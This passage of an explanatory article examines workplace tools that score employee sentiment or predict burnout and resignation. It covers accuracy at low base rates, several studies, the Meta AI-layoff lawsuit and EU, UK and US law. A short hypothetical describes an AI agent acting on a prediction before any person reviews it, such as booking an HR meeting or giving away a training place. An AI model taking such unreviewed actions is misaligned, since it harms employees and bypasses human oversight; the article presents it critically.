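positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

| Base rate | Right flags per 1,000 people | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 25% | 175 | 75 | 70% |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |

The last two rows are realistic for some jobs. Burnout affects about 25% to 50% of clinicians in intensive care, according to *A Narrative-Driven Computational Framework for Clinician Burnout Surveillance* (2025). Most flags would be correct at those rates, but a hospital where half the intensive-care staff are burnt out needs to change the work far more than it needs to identify individuals.

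Vendors often report a correlation instead of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose scores correlate at 0.4 with how employees feel, and a firm of 1,000 people flags the 100 with the lowest scores. If scores and feelings both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 27 of those flagged are among the unhappiest 100. Picking names at random would find ten, so the score does help. But about 23 of the flagged people feel better than the average colleague.

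A correlation of 0.4 is also a high estimate for chat. Ringwald and colleagues found 0.42 when comparing people with one another, but those people talked every day about how they had felt. Even with a correlation of 0.7, only about 47 of the 100 flags would be right.

### When acting on a flag pays

A tool whose flags are wrong about three times out of four can still be worth using if a wrong flag does little harm. Acting on all 130 flags, of which 35 are right and 95 are wrong, does more good than harm only if the harm of a wrong flag is less than 35 ÷ 95, or about 37%, of the benefit of a right one.

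Suppose the firm responds to each flag by privately offering to review the person's workload. Helping someone who would otherwise have left gains 10 points, and an unnecessary offer loses 1 point in time and awkwardness. The ratio of loss to gain is 0.1, well under the limit, and the firm gains a net 255 points (350 − 95).

That assumes the offer works every time. If it changes the outcome for only one leaver in five, a correct flag is worth 2 points on average and the ratio rises to 0.5. The offer then does slightly more harm than good (70 − 95 = −25), even though the tool is just as accurate.

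If the firm dismisses everyone the tool flags, a correct flag brings little benefit, because the person was going to leave anyway and the firm only gains some control over the date. When a flag is wrong, someone loses their job and the firm loses an employee who would have stayed. If the benefit is 2 points and the harm is 20, the ratio of harm to benefit is 10, about 27 times the limit. Dismissal would be justified on those values only if more than 91% of flags were correct. With the same sensitivity, the tool could wrongly flag only three of the 950 people who stay.

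These points are invented. An employer that sets its own points will be tempted to count only the harm to itself, although most of the harm of a wrongful dismissal falls on the employee.

The firm should also compare the offer with one that requires no flags, such as telling all 1,000 employees that they can ask for a workload review. Nobody would have to read their messages, and employees wouldn't wonder why they had been chosen. Some people who need help won't ask for it, which is the best argument for a tool that finds them, but the tool in this example also misses 15 of the 50 employees who leave.

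### Studies that predict burnout or departure

Most of the published studies are small, and many tested their methods on the same people or posts used to build them, or on outcomes other than the one an employer cares about. Estévez-Mujica and Quintane, for example, tested their burnout model only on the people whose data they used to build it.

*BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) looked for burnout among volunteer and professional programmers who contribute to open-source projects on GitHub. Of the 68 contributors studied, ten had publicly disclosed burnout, twelve had cut their contributions sharply without disclosing burnout, and the other 46 served as a comparison group. The method combines 14 signals, including work outside a person's usual hours, the number of code changes, negative tone and phrases such as "running on empty". It compares each person with their own past, so someone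 who has always written curtly doesn't score badly for it.

A sustained rise in the risk score preceded six of the ten disclosures by 6 to 15 months. Also counting unusually high peaks raised this to eight. All ten people had a raised score at some point, but that is weak evidence, because almost anyone's score will probably be high at some point if it moves up and down for years.

Sanko and colleagues learned the weights of the 14 signals from labelled cases, and they acknowledge the risk of fitting so many weights when only ten cases were confirmed. The method would therefore probably do worse than six out of ten on new people. They also identified burnout by public disclosure, which is unusual and puts people who burn out quietly in the comparison group.

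Sanko and colleagues' method treats more work outside normal hours, one of its two dominant signals, as a sign of exhaustion. But at the Italian company Estévez-Mujica and Quintane studied, people who sent more late email were less burnt out. A firm that took the rule from one study and applied it to staff like those in the other would flag the wrong people. Sanko and colleagues say their score is a reason to check in on someone and offer support, not a diagnosis.

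Merhbene, Nath and colleagues (2022) show in *BurnoutEnsemble* how much the base rate matters. They collected 13,568 Reddit posts, of which 352 (2.6%) described the writer's own burnout. When they tested simple classifiers on a set in which half the posts were about burnout, the better ones were right 82% to 89% of the time. On held-out posts with a realistic burnout rate of 2.6%, their best combined model found 93% of the burnout posts, but its F1 score of 0.43 implies that only about 28% of the posts it flagged were about burnout. A buyer who saw only the first test would expect far fewer false alarms.

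The classifiers' task was easier than an employer's in one respect, because most of the other posts came from forums about subjects such as jokes, books and personal finance. The classifiers did slightly worse at telling burnout from depression. The study labelled posts and did not diagnose anyone.

*Cyber Exodus* (2026) used posts from online communities of cybersecurity workers. A language model given a few examples correctly judged whether a post expressed work-related distress for 87.8% of 82 held-out posts, and a cheaper word-count classifier was correct for 84.2%. The study used the cheaper classifier, which marked 144,652 posts, or 40.8% of the collection, as distressed. With only 82 test posts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%. At 84%, about 56,000 posts in the collection would have the wrong label. That may be tolerable when describing a profession, but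 less so when each post is linked to a named person. The test also didn't check whether the writers later quit.

The closest evidence on resignations concerns how employees use language in email, not sentiment. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 10.24 million internal emails at a mid-sized technology firm to see how closely employees' language matched their colleagues'. People who adapted quickly after joining were less likely to be dismissed. Those who adapted but whose language later drifted away from their colleagues' were more likely to resign. These are patterns across a workforce. To judge whether a particular person is likely to resign, a manager would still need to know how many people stay after their language drifts.

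*WELD* tested a model that used facial expressions from each person's first 30 days of data to predict who would leave a Chinese technology team. On people left out of the training, it reached an AUC of 0.79, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen leaver a higher risk than a randomly chosen stayer 79% of the time. But people with short stays were over-represented among the leavers, and the model had mostly learned to recognise short stays. In comparisons between people still employed at the same time, the equivalent figure fell to 0.52, where 0.50 is guessing. A vendor that reported only the 0.79 would be selling a model that predicts departures little better than chance. The terms for using the *WELD* data forbid any decision about an individual's employment.

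### Software that looks for bullying managers

Other tools flag people for how they treat others. *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses* (Dunham, 2026) describes tools that use language models to scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment. Vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay market AI tools for finding misconduct in workplace messages.

The case for flagging abusive managers is stronger than the case for predicting resignations. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that the software can track a manager's messages, including private ones, across years and several subordinates. A manager may be charming in meetings but vicious in direct messages to one person. That person may be afraid to complain, and colleagues may not believe it.

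Detecting written bullying also requires less guesswork. If a manager writes "You're useless and everyone knows it", the message is itself the misconduct, so nobody has to infer what the manager feels. An investigator can read it and decide whether the software was right, whereas a prediction that someone will resign can't be checked until the person resigns or stays.

The software can't detect anything said in person, and a bully who knows about it can stop writing things down. To also warns that the software captures only "fragments of a relationship", so harsh words may come from a manager setting a fair limit or from two friends joking. He recommends using flags to decide which cases a person should look at first, and asking vendors for error rates that an outsider has verified, including rates for different groups.

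Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, told Dunham that staff who already trust their employer may accept such monitoring as protection, while others will see it as Big Brother. Staff may therefore dislike the software most in the workplaces that most need a way to catch bullies. Hurley wants leaders to explain the monitoring face to face and involve employees in its design, though he thinks relying on goodwill alone leaves staff exposed.

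Dunham cites a Harris Poll in which six in ten American workers said they currently had a toxic boss. That figure would be a poor base rate for this software, because people call a boss toxic for many kinds of behavior that no message would show, such as taking credit for their work.

### From a score to a decision

Even a firm that knows how uncertain its scores are can fail to account for that uncertainty when it makes a decision. In the earlier example, Mina is happier than Oscar, but her curt messages score lower than his.

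A ranked list puts Mina near the bottom and Oscar near the top. It doesn't show how large the gaps between people are, and somebody has to come last even in a month when everyone is content. Suppose each monthly score has a random error of 0.1, and two people score −0.12 and −0.18. The list doesn't show that there is about a one-in-three chance their true order is the reverse.

A threshold can separate people whose scores are almost the same. With a cut-off at −0.15, someone at −0.16 gets a flag and someone at −0.14 doesn't. Wrong flags also accumulate when the test is repeated. If a tool wrongly flagged 10% of staff each month and the errors were independent, 72% of the people who should never be flagged would have at least one flag after a year. In practice the errors are not independent, because someone who writes curtly usually does so every month. Fewer people then get a wrong flag,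 but the same people get it repeatedly, and a manager may mistake six flags for six separate pieces of evidence.

A written summary can leave out the numbers. A language model given Mina's messages and her flag might write, "Mina appears increasingly disengaged and may be considering leaving." A few genuine quotations would make this convincing, but a manager couldn't tell from it that most people with the same flag stay. If someone later pastes the sentence into the notes for her annual review, another model may treat it as an established fact.

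A more accurate summary would be harder to misuse. It could read, "Fourteen of Mina's 60 messages scored negative this month, compared with 12 last month. Ten of the 14 are about a server fault. About three in four people with this flag stay." It should also link to the messages so that anyone with permission to read them can check it.

An AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks as well as write about them, can act on a prediction before a person has considered it. It might book Mina a meeting with HR, give her place on a training course to someone else, or leave her off a new project because she may not be there to finish it. Each of these actions is either taken or not, so a 27% chance of her leaving can lead to the same result as a 90% chance. Small actions, such as giving away a training place, are the most likely to escape notice because they don't get a formal hearing.

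If a firm uses an agent at all, it can limit the agent to actions that are easy to reverse and harmless when the flag is wrong, such as reminding everyone in a department about the support on offer. The firm should also pass along each flag's probability at every step and delete old flags on a fixed date.

### How treatment can make a flag look right

Once managers act on flags, the firm can no longer judge the tool just by counting who leaves, because a mistaken flag that drives someone to resign then counts as a correct prediction. Suppose managers stop giving flagged people interesting work because they expect them to leave, and 20 of the 95 people flagged by mistake get fed up and resign. Now 55 of the 130 flagged people have left, so the tool appears to be right 42% of the time instead of 27%. Its apparent sensitivity also rises, from 70% to 79%, because 55 of the 70 people who left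 had a flag.

The same thing could happen to Mina. Her manager becomes less friendly and sends her less work. She writes less and sounds more irritated, so her score falls, and the manager concludes that the software detected the problem early.

Helping flagged employees, by contrast, makes the tool look less accurate. If 35 of the 130 people flagged would have left, but support persuades 15 of them to stay, only 20 leave and the tool appears to be right about 15% of the time. The firm could then cancel the scheme even though it was working.

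If a firm dismisses the people a tool flags, nobody can find out which of them would have stayed, so the tool's errors stay hidden. To measure the tool's accuracy, the firm has to record the predictions for a while without showing them to managers, then see who leaves. To measure whether support helps, it can run a staggered trial like the one for the coach, offering support to a random half of the flagged people first.

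### Does it help if a person decides?

Employers often reply that the software only advises and a human makes the decision. This can be a good safeguard, because a manager may know that someone's father has just died, or that "kill the job" is ordinary jargon.

Suppose a reviewer with such knowledge upholds 80% of the correct flags and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. Of the 130 flags, 28 correct ones and about 28 wrong ones remain. The share that are correct rises from 27% to about 50%, a large improvement that still leaves about half of the remaining people flagged by mistake. If the reviewer instead approves 90% of flags without looking closely, about 117 remain and still only 27% are correct, yet the firm can say, as in the first case, that a human decided.

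Experiments with job applications suggest that people often follow AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

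People may review a tool's output less carefully when the tool is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI. They spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. A firm therefore can't assume that adding human review to a good tool will make decisions much more accurate than the tool alone.

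Participants in both experiments had never met the applicants. A manager who has worked with someone for three years has much more evidence to weigh against a score and may be harder to sway. But a senior leader cutting hundreds of jobs from a spreadsheet knows most of those employees no better than a recruiter knows applicants.

Surveys suggest that many managers already use AI for such decisions, but the best-known figures come from a company with an interest in the subject. Resume Builder, a website that offers tools for writing job applications, polled 1,342 American managers in June 2025. Six in ten said they used AI to make decisions about their direct reports. Of these, 77% said they used it for promotions and 64% for dismissals, and more than one in five said they often let it make the final decision without human input.

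Resume Builder gets more publicity from the poll if the results are striking. "Using AI" for a dismissal could also mean anything from letting a chatbot choose the person to asking it to tidy up the letter. The poll is reasonable evidence that some managers use AI in dismissals, but the percentages deserve little weight, and they don't show how many managers used sentiment scores.

An employer can test its reviewers by having them write down their view of an employee before they see whether the tool flagged that person, and by mixing in some people it did not flag. It can also count how often reviewers reject a flag. If about 73% of flags are wrong and reviewers reject only 2%, they are missing nearly all of the errors. Reviewers need time to look into each case, and rejecting a flag must not require more justification than approving it.

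### The Meta lawsuit

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the employees selected sued it anonymously in federal court in California. The case appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026). Meta has told the court that people decided whom to lay off.

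*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists systems that the employees say Meta used to score and rank staff, including an AI assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' communications and documents, AI-assisted performance reviews, and dashboards of how much each person used AI. Their complaint also describes productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the layoff list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

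The employees' main argument concerns protected leave, which is time off that employers can't legally punish people for taking. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that all 26 had taken such leave and had asked for or received adjustments for a disability. Eight were women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four were men who had taken parental leave. Someone who is away types nothing and uses no AI tools, so their scores fall. The employees allege that Meta didn't allow for this and so selected people on leave disproportionately often. They also argue that the method hurt women more than men, because women take more leave for pregnancy and caring.

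Meta denies this. Linh Doan, one of its HR directors, stated in a court declaration that business leaders chose whom to lay off by criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, location and specialised skills. She said that AI made no selection decision, and that leave and disability played no part in choosing any of the 26. However, the employees allege that AI-assisted tools had influenced performance reviews. If that were true, a score could have affected the layoffs through past ratings, even if a person made every final choice. The court has not established whether this happened.

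That same week, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs with a temporary restraining order. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", but did not find that the employees were likely to win. As Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains, he reasoned that money could later make up for most of their losses, such as health insurance and unvested shares. But he ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four employees with Meta-sponsored visas, because they might have to leave the country if they didn't find new work within 60 days.

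Orrick felt bound to accept Meta's account for the time being because the employees had nothing to rebut it with. He wrote that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (Wiessner, 2026, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is…*). The employees' lawyers said that Meta held virtually all the relevant information. The employees had also signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process outside the courts, and *Wave of the Future Meta Faces Novel Suit for Allegedly Using AI* (2026) reports that they had already begun it. The lawsuit asks only for their jobs to be preserved during arbitration.

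Meta opposed a longer-lasting order in August, arguing in a filing summarised in MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026) that it would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent". On 24 August, Orrick said that the employees were unlikely to get the order. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026), the latest report on the case, states that the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that they would probably succeed. He thought their claims better suited to arbitration, where they can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. Arbitration is confidential, so the public may never learn what such an audit finds.

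The case concerns productivity scores. The reported allegations mention messages and email as data sources, but include no claim that Meta scored their tone or dismissed anyone for sounding unhappy. The case is therefore not evidence that employers fire people over sentiment scores. The courts also have not found that Meta used AI unlawfully.

However, the alleged problem with leave would affect many tools that track mood. A method that treats silence or a shrinking circle of contacts as withdrawal will tend to flag a new parent who is at home with a baby. In Sanko and colleagues' method, a fall in code changes and reviews raises the disengagement score, so three months of parental leave could look like burnout. A firm should treat those months as missing data and ignore the first weeks after someone returns, when they have little to write about.

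### Scoring workplaces for union risk

Scores for groups can also lead to decisions against people, even when no individual can be identified. Business Insider reported in April 2020 that Whole Foods, the American supermarket chain owned by Amazon, used a heat map to rank its roughly 500 stores by the risk that their workers would unionise. The map combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, distance to the nearest union office and "team member sentiment". According to a company document, its purpose was to direct resources to the stores that most needed them and deal with problems early.

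The sentiment figures in that report came from internal employee surveys on matters such as whether staff felt supported and respected. The report shows that a large employer has used measures of how staff feel to estimate whether they would organise. It isn't evidence that Whole Foods scored anyone's messages, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside software that reads chat. Software that scored a store's chat could supply such measures every week.

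Such a ranking would probably produce many false alarms, because union drives are rare. If workers at five of 500 stores were going to organise, a tool as accurate as the one in the resignation example would correctly flag three or four stores and wrongly flag about 50. A wrong flag does little harm if the employer uses the ranking to find and fix problems such as broken freezers or a bad rota. But if the employer uses it to decide where to send consultants to discourage a union, or which staff to watch more closely, it interferes with people's right to organise, and the damage is greater at the stores where workers were going to do so.

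Hiding individual names doesn't protect staff from this use, because the employer is interested in the store as a whole. Employees who learn of it have a reason to rate their managers highly or skip the survey, so the employer may hear less about the broken freezers.

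## What the law allows

Suppose the invented firm has offices in Dublin, London, New York and San Francisco. The same Slack dashboard would fall under different rules in each city, and hardly any of those rules mention sentiment scores. So the firm has to look to laws on data protection, AI, employment and discrimination, as they stand in December 2026, to work out what it may do.

### Whether an employer may read the messages

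In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers employees' messages, including those they write on company accounts. An employer needs a legal ground for processing them, and consent is usually a poor one because employees must give it freely, and few feel free to refuse their employer. Clicking "accept" on a new Slack policy probably isn't free consent, but an employee might freely consent to a voluntary trial if they can leave without giving a reason and their manager never sees the results.

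Most employers would rely on "legitimate interests" instead. To use this ground, an employer must have a genuine purpose and need the data for it, and employees' interests must not outweigh its own. The employer would find it hard to show that it needs chat messages, because an anonymous survey serves much the same purpose and intrudes far less. It would struggle to convince a regulator if the messages added as little to the survey as they did in the invented trial.

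Chat also contains information about health, religion, union membership and other matters that the GDPR protects more strictly. An employee who writes "Chemo on Thursday, back Monday" has put health data into the scoring software. The employer then needs a further legal ground under Article 9, and wanting to measure a team's mood is unlikely to qualify. Filtering out such messages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the filter has to process them first.

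Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In it, the employer describes what it plans to do, why it needs to, what could go wrong for employees and how it will prevent that. Regulators treat systematic monitoring and the weak position of employees as signs of high risk, so scoring the sentiment of employees' chat messages would almost certainly require an assessment.

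Human rights law also protects private conversations, so a ban on personal messages doesn't entitle an employer to read them all. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on an account he had opened for work, and dismissed him for using it privately. He knew the company banned private use, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of his right to private life, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether he knew how far the monitoring went, whether the company had good reasons for it, or whether something less intrusive would have worked.

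The UK kept the GDPR's framework when it left the EU, and the European Court of Human Rights still has jurisdiction there. In 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers. The regulator expects employers to choose the least intrusive method that works, assess the risks first and tell staff about the monitoring. It accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime, and considers consent rarely suitable.

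American employers have much more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally allows a company to look at messages stored on systems it provides, and a signed policy usually counts as consent to wider monitoring. The Act doesn't allow a company to break into an employee's personal email.

Labour law sets a firmer limit. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and conditions with each other, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on those discussions or give the impression that it does. Complaints in a team channel about weekend releases may well be protected. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed stricter limits on electronic monitoring. An acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, but the Act did not change. A company that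 used chat scores to rank stores by how likely their staff were to unionise would risk a complaint under the Act.

### Whether it may infer feelings from them

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists it among nine prohibited practices, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission, which oversees the Act, applies the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data that software extracts from a person's body or physical behaviour. On that reading, the ban covers a dashboard of team mood only if the dashboard uses such data.

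The Commission's guidelines contain many examples, which the law firm Lewis Silkin summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

| What the software does at work | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Infers emotion from the way someone types | Yes |
| Infers anger from a call-centre worker's voice or webcam | Yes |
| Infers emotion from voice and video in remote meetings, to prevent conflict | Yes |
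| Counts how often a newsreader smiles | No |
| Concludes from the smile that the newsreader is happy | Yes |
| Analyses written text to define the tone of an article | No |

Oddly, the ban can apply to one way of analyzing a message and not another. If an employee types "Fine, I'll do it," her employer breaks the ban by using software to infer from her typing rhythm that she is angry, but not by using it to infer the same thing from her words.

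The text of the ban doesn't limit it to biometric data. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out, Article 5(1)(f) refers to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person", not to "emotion recognition systems". Only the definition of the second term, in Article 3(39), requires biometric data. The Commission reads the two provisions together and so applies the limit to the ban. Recital 44, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, supports this reading because its explanation of the ban refers to biometric data.

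Practical reasons also support drawing the line there. People have limited control over their faces and voices, but they choose their words and usually expect someone to read them. A ban on inferring any emotion from text could also prohibit useful and fairly harmless tools, such as software that groups survey comments by theme or warns writers that an email sounds rude.

One argument against leaving text out of the ban is that the Act's own reasons for it all apply to text too. Recital 44 cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition, its failure to work equally well for everyone, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Sentiment scores also work much better for some people than for others, and a manager who reads a mood score has the same power over staff whether the score came from a webcam or from Slack. Text may even be more intrusive, since it also contains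 what people think about their pay and their boss.

The Commission is probably right about what the Act means, given the definition and the recital, but the reasons for the ban don't justify treating text so differently. A court could still disagree, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission's text example is also a weak precedent for employers, because finding the tone of an article is a different task from finding out how its writer feels. The law firm CMS describes the exclusion more broadly in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, as covering systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data, and an employer that scores chat messages depends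 on that broader reading.

The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban on inferring emotions from biometric data covers products that do so only as a secondary function, such as software that mainly transcribes meetings. An employer that scores only the words in a transcript has a good argument that it uses no biometric data. That argument mostly fails if the product also uses tone of voice to decide whether "great" was sarcastic. A firm should ask its vendor which signals go into the score and switch off any that come from voice, video or typing.

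Calling the output something other than an emotion doesn't help a tool comply with the Act. The Commission treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion, and the Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, so a tool that estimates job satisfaction from employees' faces would be hard to defend. The legal status of mood is less certain, because neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish it from emotion.

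Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign. Freshfields, another law firm, reports in *EU AI Act unpacked* that the Commission extends the ban to them. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the question open because the ban mentions only emotions, but it notes that the Dutch regulator includes intentions too. A vendor that offers to predict resignations from video calls may therefore be selling something illegal.

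The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. Lewis Silkin notes that it doesn't cover detecting burnout or depression at work, so an employer can't use cameras to find exhausted staff, even as part of a wellbeing programme. The ban doesn't cover software that looks for burnout in text, but the results are very close to health data and are subject to all the GDPR's restrictions on it.

A tool outside the ban still has to satisfy data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place. In 2022, three years before the ban took effect, the Hungarian regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and said employees' interests had to be weighed separately because of their subordinate position. Since the decision didn't depend on the data being biometric,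 a regulator could use the same reasoning against sentiment scores based on chat messages.

EU law does cover text for one group of workers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. They may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source, to process private conversations, including those between workers and their representatives, or to predict whether workers will organise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and an employer would need to check whether its own country has done so. The directive doesn't protect an office worker on Slack, but it supports the narrower reading of the AI Act because it shows that EU legislators could write a ban that included text when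 they wanted one.

Neither the UK nor the US has a general ban on inferring employees' emotions. But the Americans with Disabilities Act bars US employers from making medical inquiries of employees unless they are job-related and necessary for the business. Using a tool that claims to detect depression in email could count as a medical inquiry, even if nobody asks the employee a question.

### Whether it may act on the result

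A text tool that the AI Act doesn't ban can still be "high-risk", which means it is permitted but subject to extra duties. At work, this category covers AI intended for making decisions about terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring or evaluating their performance and behaviour. The classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, not on whether it analyses text or biometric data.

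The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat monitoring alone as enough to make a system high-risk, even if the monitoring never affects pay or hours. Behaviour includes how people interact with colleagues and whether they engage with trade unions. None of the Commission's workplace examples is a sentiment tool, but it classes one fairly similar system as high-risk. In that example, a law firm's software scores associates on billing, turnaround times, responsiveness to email and participation in firm activities, then uses the score to allocate clients.

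In other examples, software that gives feedback only to the employee, such as quiz results from voluntary training, isn't high-risk. Neither is a tool that warns a worker about a possible mistake without telling the employer. By that reasoning, an assistant that privately tells Mina her draft sounds curt would be treated very differently from one that reports it to her manager.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. A vendor can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as compiling attendance records that employees entered themselves. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses their data to evaluate them as individuals. Splitting the work between several programs or AI agents doesn't avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influences the decision.

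These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published in May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a vendor's blog, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to override the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and watch for problems. People can demand an explanation of certain decisions that relied on the system. A firm that buys a general survey tool and uses it to choose whom to dismiss may take on the developer's duties, because it has changed the tool's purpose.

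None of these duties applies yet to workplace tools. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A vendor that lawfully puts a system on the market before the duties start can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. Vendors therefore have a reason to release early and change little. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model behind a score would count as a significant change, even though the replacement can alter thousands of labels.

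Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right, with a few exceptions, not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Dismissal clearly has such effects. Employers usually answer that a manager makes the final choice, but the Court of Justice weakened that defence in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case. It held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score when refusing a loan. The same reasoning would probably apply if a manager approved 90% of a tool's flags without looking closely.

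In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules to allow more decisions without human involvement, provided the employer tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, which chat often contains.

In the US, the legal limits on using sentiment scores come mostly from discrimination law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms people of one race or sex and the employer can't show that it is job-related and necessary. Using a sentiment tool that rates African American English as angry is a clear example of a practice that could be illegal under this rule. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring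 them. The Meta lawsuit's allegations about protected leave show how using a score could also lead to claims under other employment laws.

Two sets of California regulations cover software. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has explicitly applied discrimination law to automated decision systems. Its rules cover tools that merely assist a human decision, require employers to keep the data for four years, and make testing for bias relevant to an employer's defence. The state's privacy agency has separate rules for larger businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as promotion and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, those businesses must give notice beforehand, explain the system's use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. A manager counts as a real decision-maker only if they know how to interpret the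 score, consider other information and have the power to reject the score.

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in employment and other important decisions in 2024. Legislators later moved its start from February to 30 June 2026 while they argued over whether to rewrite it. Descriptions of the 2024 version may no longer apply, so an employer there should check with the state legislature for the text now in force.

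Checking a tool for discrimination can require data that employers are supposed to avoid collecting. The EU's 2026 amendment lets both developers and employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They may do so only if artificial or anonymised data would be inadequate, no other party has access, and they delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A firm that wants an outside auditor to hold the data, as many employees would prefer, may therefore need a different legal ground, such as the explicit consent of volunteers.

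### Whom the employer must tell

The GDPR requires employers to tell employees what data they collect, why, on what legal basis, how long they keep it and who receives it. A notice such as "We may monitor communications for business purposes" is too vague to inform employees that software will score the tone of their messages. Employers must also inform clients and suppliers whose emails the software processes, which is one reason to exclude external email from the analysis.

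Staff representatives often have rights as well. A German works council, which represents employees inside a company, must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. From December 2027, employers across the EU will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. These rules can also apply to companies based outside the EU that assess people in it, as Faegre Drinker (2026) warned American and British firms.

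Three American states require private employers to disclose electronic monitoring, but in much less detail.

| State | What the employer must do | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Give written notice on hiring, get it acknowledged and post it where staff can see it | Up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 after that |
| Connecticut | Give prior written notice of the types of monitoring and post it | Up to $500, $1,000 and $3,000 |
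| Delaware | Show an electronic notice each day that staff use the system, or get a one-time notice acknowledged | $100 per violation |

An employer could comply in New York by telling new staff that it may monitor their email at any time, without mentioning AI, sentiment or morale. Laws like New York's prevent wholly secret monitoring, but an employee who signed the notice five years ago may not know that a dashboard now shows the team's mood. California's privacy law goes further by requiring larger businesses to tell employees what categories of information they collect and why.

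### Three uses compared

The table gives the likely position of three text-only tools at the invented firm.

| Use | EU ban on emotion inference | EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | Main difficulty today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary of survey comments | Outside | Probably not, if it evaluates nobody | Keeping comments anonymous |
| Live team mood dashboard built from chat | Probably outside | Uncertain; safer to assume yes | Showing that the firm needs the messages |
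| Individual score used in layoffs | Probably outside | Yes | Automated decisions and discrimination |

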